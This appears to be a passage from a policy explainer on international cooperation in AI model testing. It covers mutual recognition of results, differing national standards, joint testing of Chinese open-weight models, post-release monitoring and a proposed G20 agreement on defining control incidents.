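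Governments also have no general arrangement for accepting one another's AI test results. In older fields, such as electrical testing, accreditation bodies in many countries recognise one another's laboratories, so a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat a test everywhere it sells a product. The Network's guidance could help prepare for a similar arrangement for AI by making results easier to compare, but it doesn't require members to accept one another's findings.

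Mutual recognition of test results would need better science as well as political agreement. Two institutes could give the same agent different pass rates because they used different AI judges. The Network could measure such differences by having every member test the same model independently and publishing how far apart the results were. Governments could reasonably rely on one another's tests if the scores differed by two points, but not yet if they differed by 20.

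Countries also disagree about what a good result is. China's score for acceptable content depends on Chinese political rules, so a European regulator would have no reason to accept it. Hacking ability is easier to agree on, because a stolen password is a problem for any government. The American and British institutes have jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Foreign institutes don't need a developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public. AISI tested two other open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them similar to closed models released four to seven months earlier.

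Monitoring after release is the weakest point in nearly every country. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* finds that third-party evaluators have mostly tested models before release and from outside the company. It recommends continuous assessment from inside the company, with detailed reports at least every three months. These reports would cover how developers use and monitor their own agents, but not what happens in the hospitals and shops that buy those agents.

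Governments need figures on AI use as well as on failures. AISI has analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to learn what tasks agents perform, which could help estimate exposure in different kinds of work. The OECD's incident monitor still has no figures on use, and the EU's monitoring duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027.

The British committee wants an international convention on AI safety and has asked for evidence on how the United Kingdom could help secure one in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. China belongs to the G20 but not to the Network. G20 members would find it difficult to agree on acceptable risk, but they might be able to agree on a definition of a control incident and a common way of counting agent runs.
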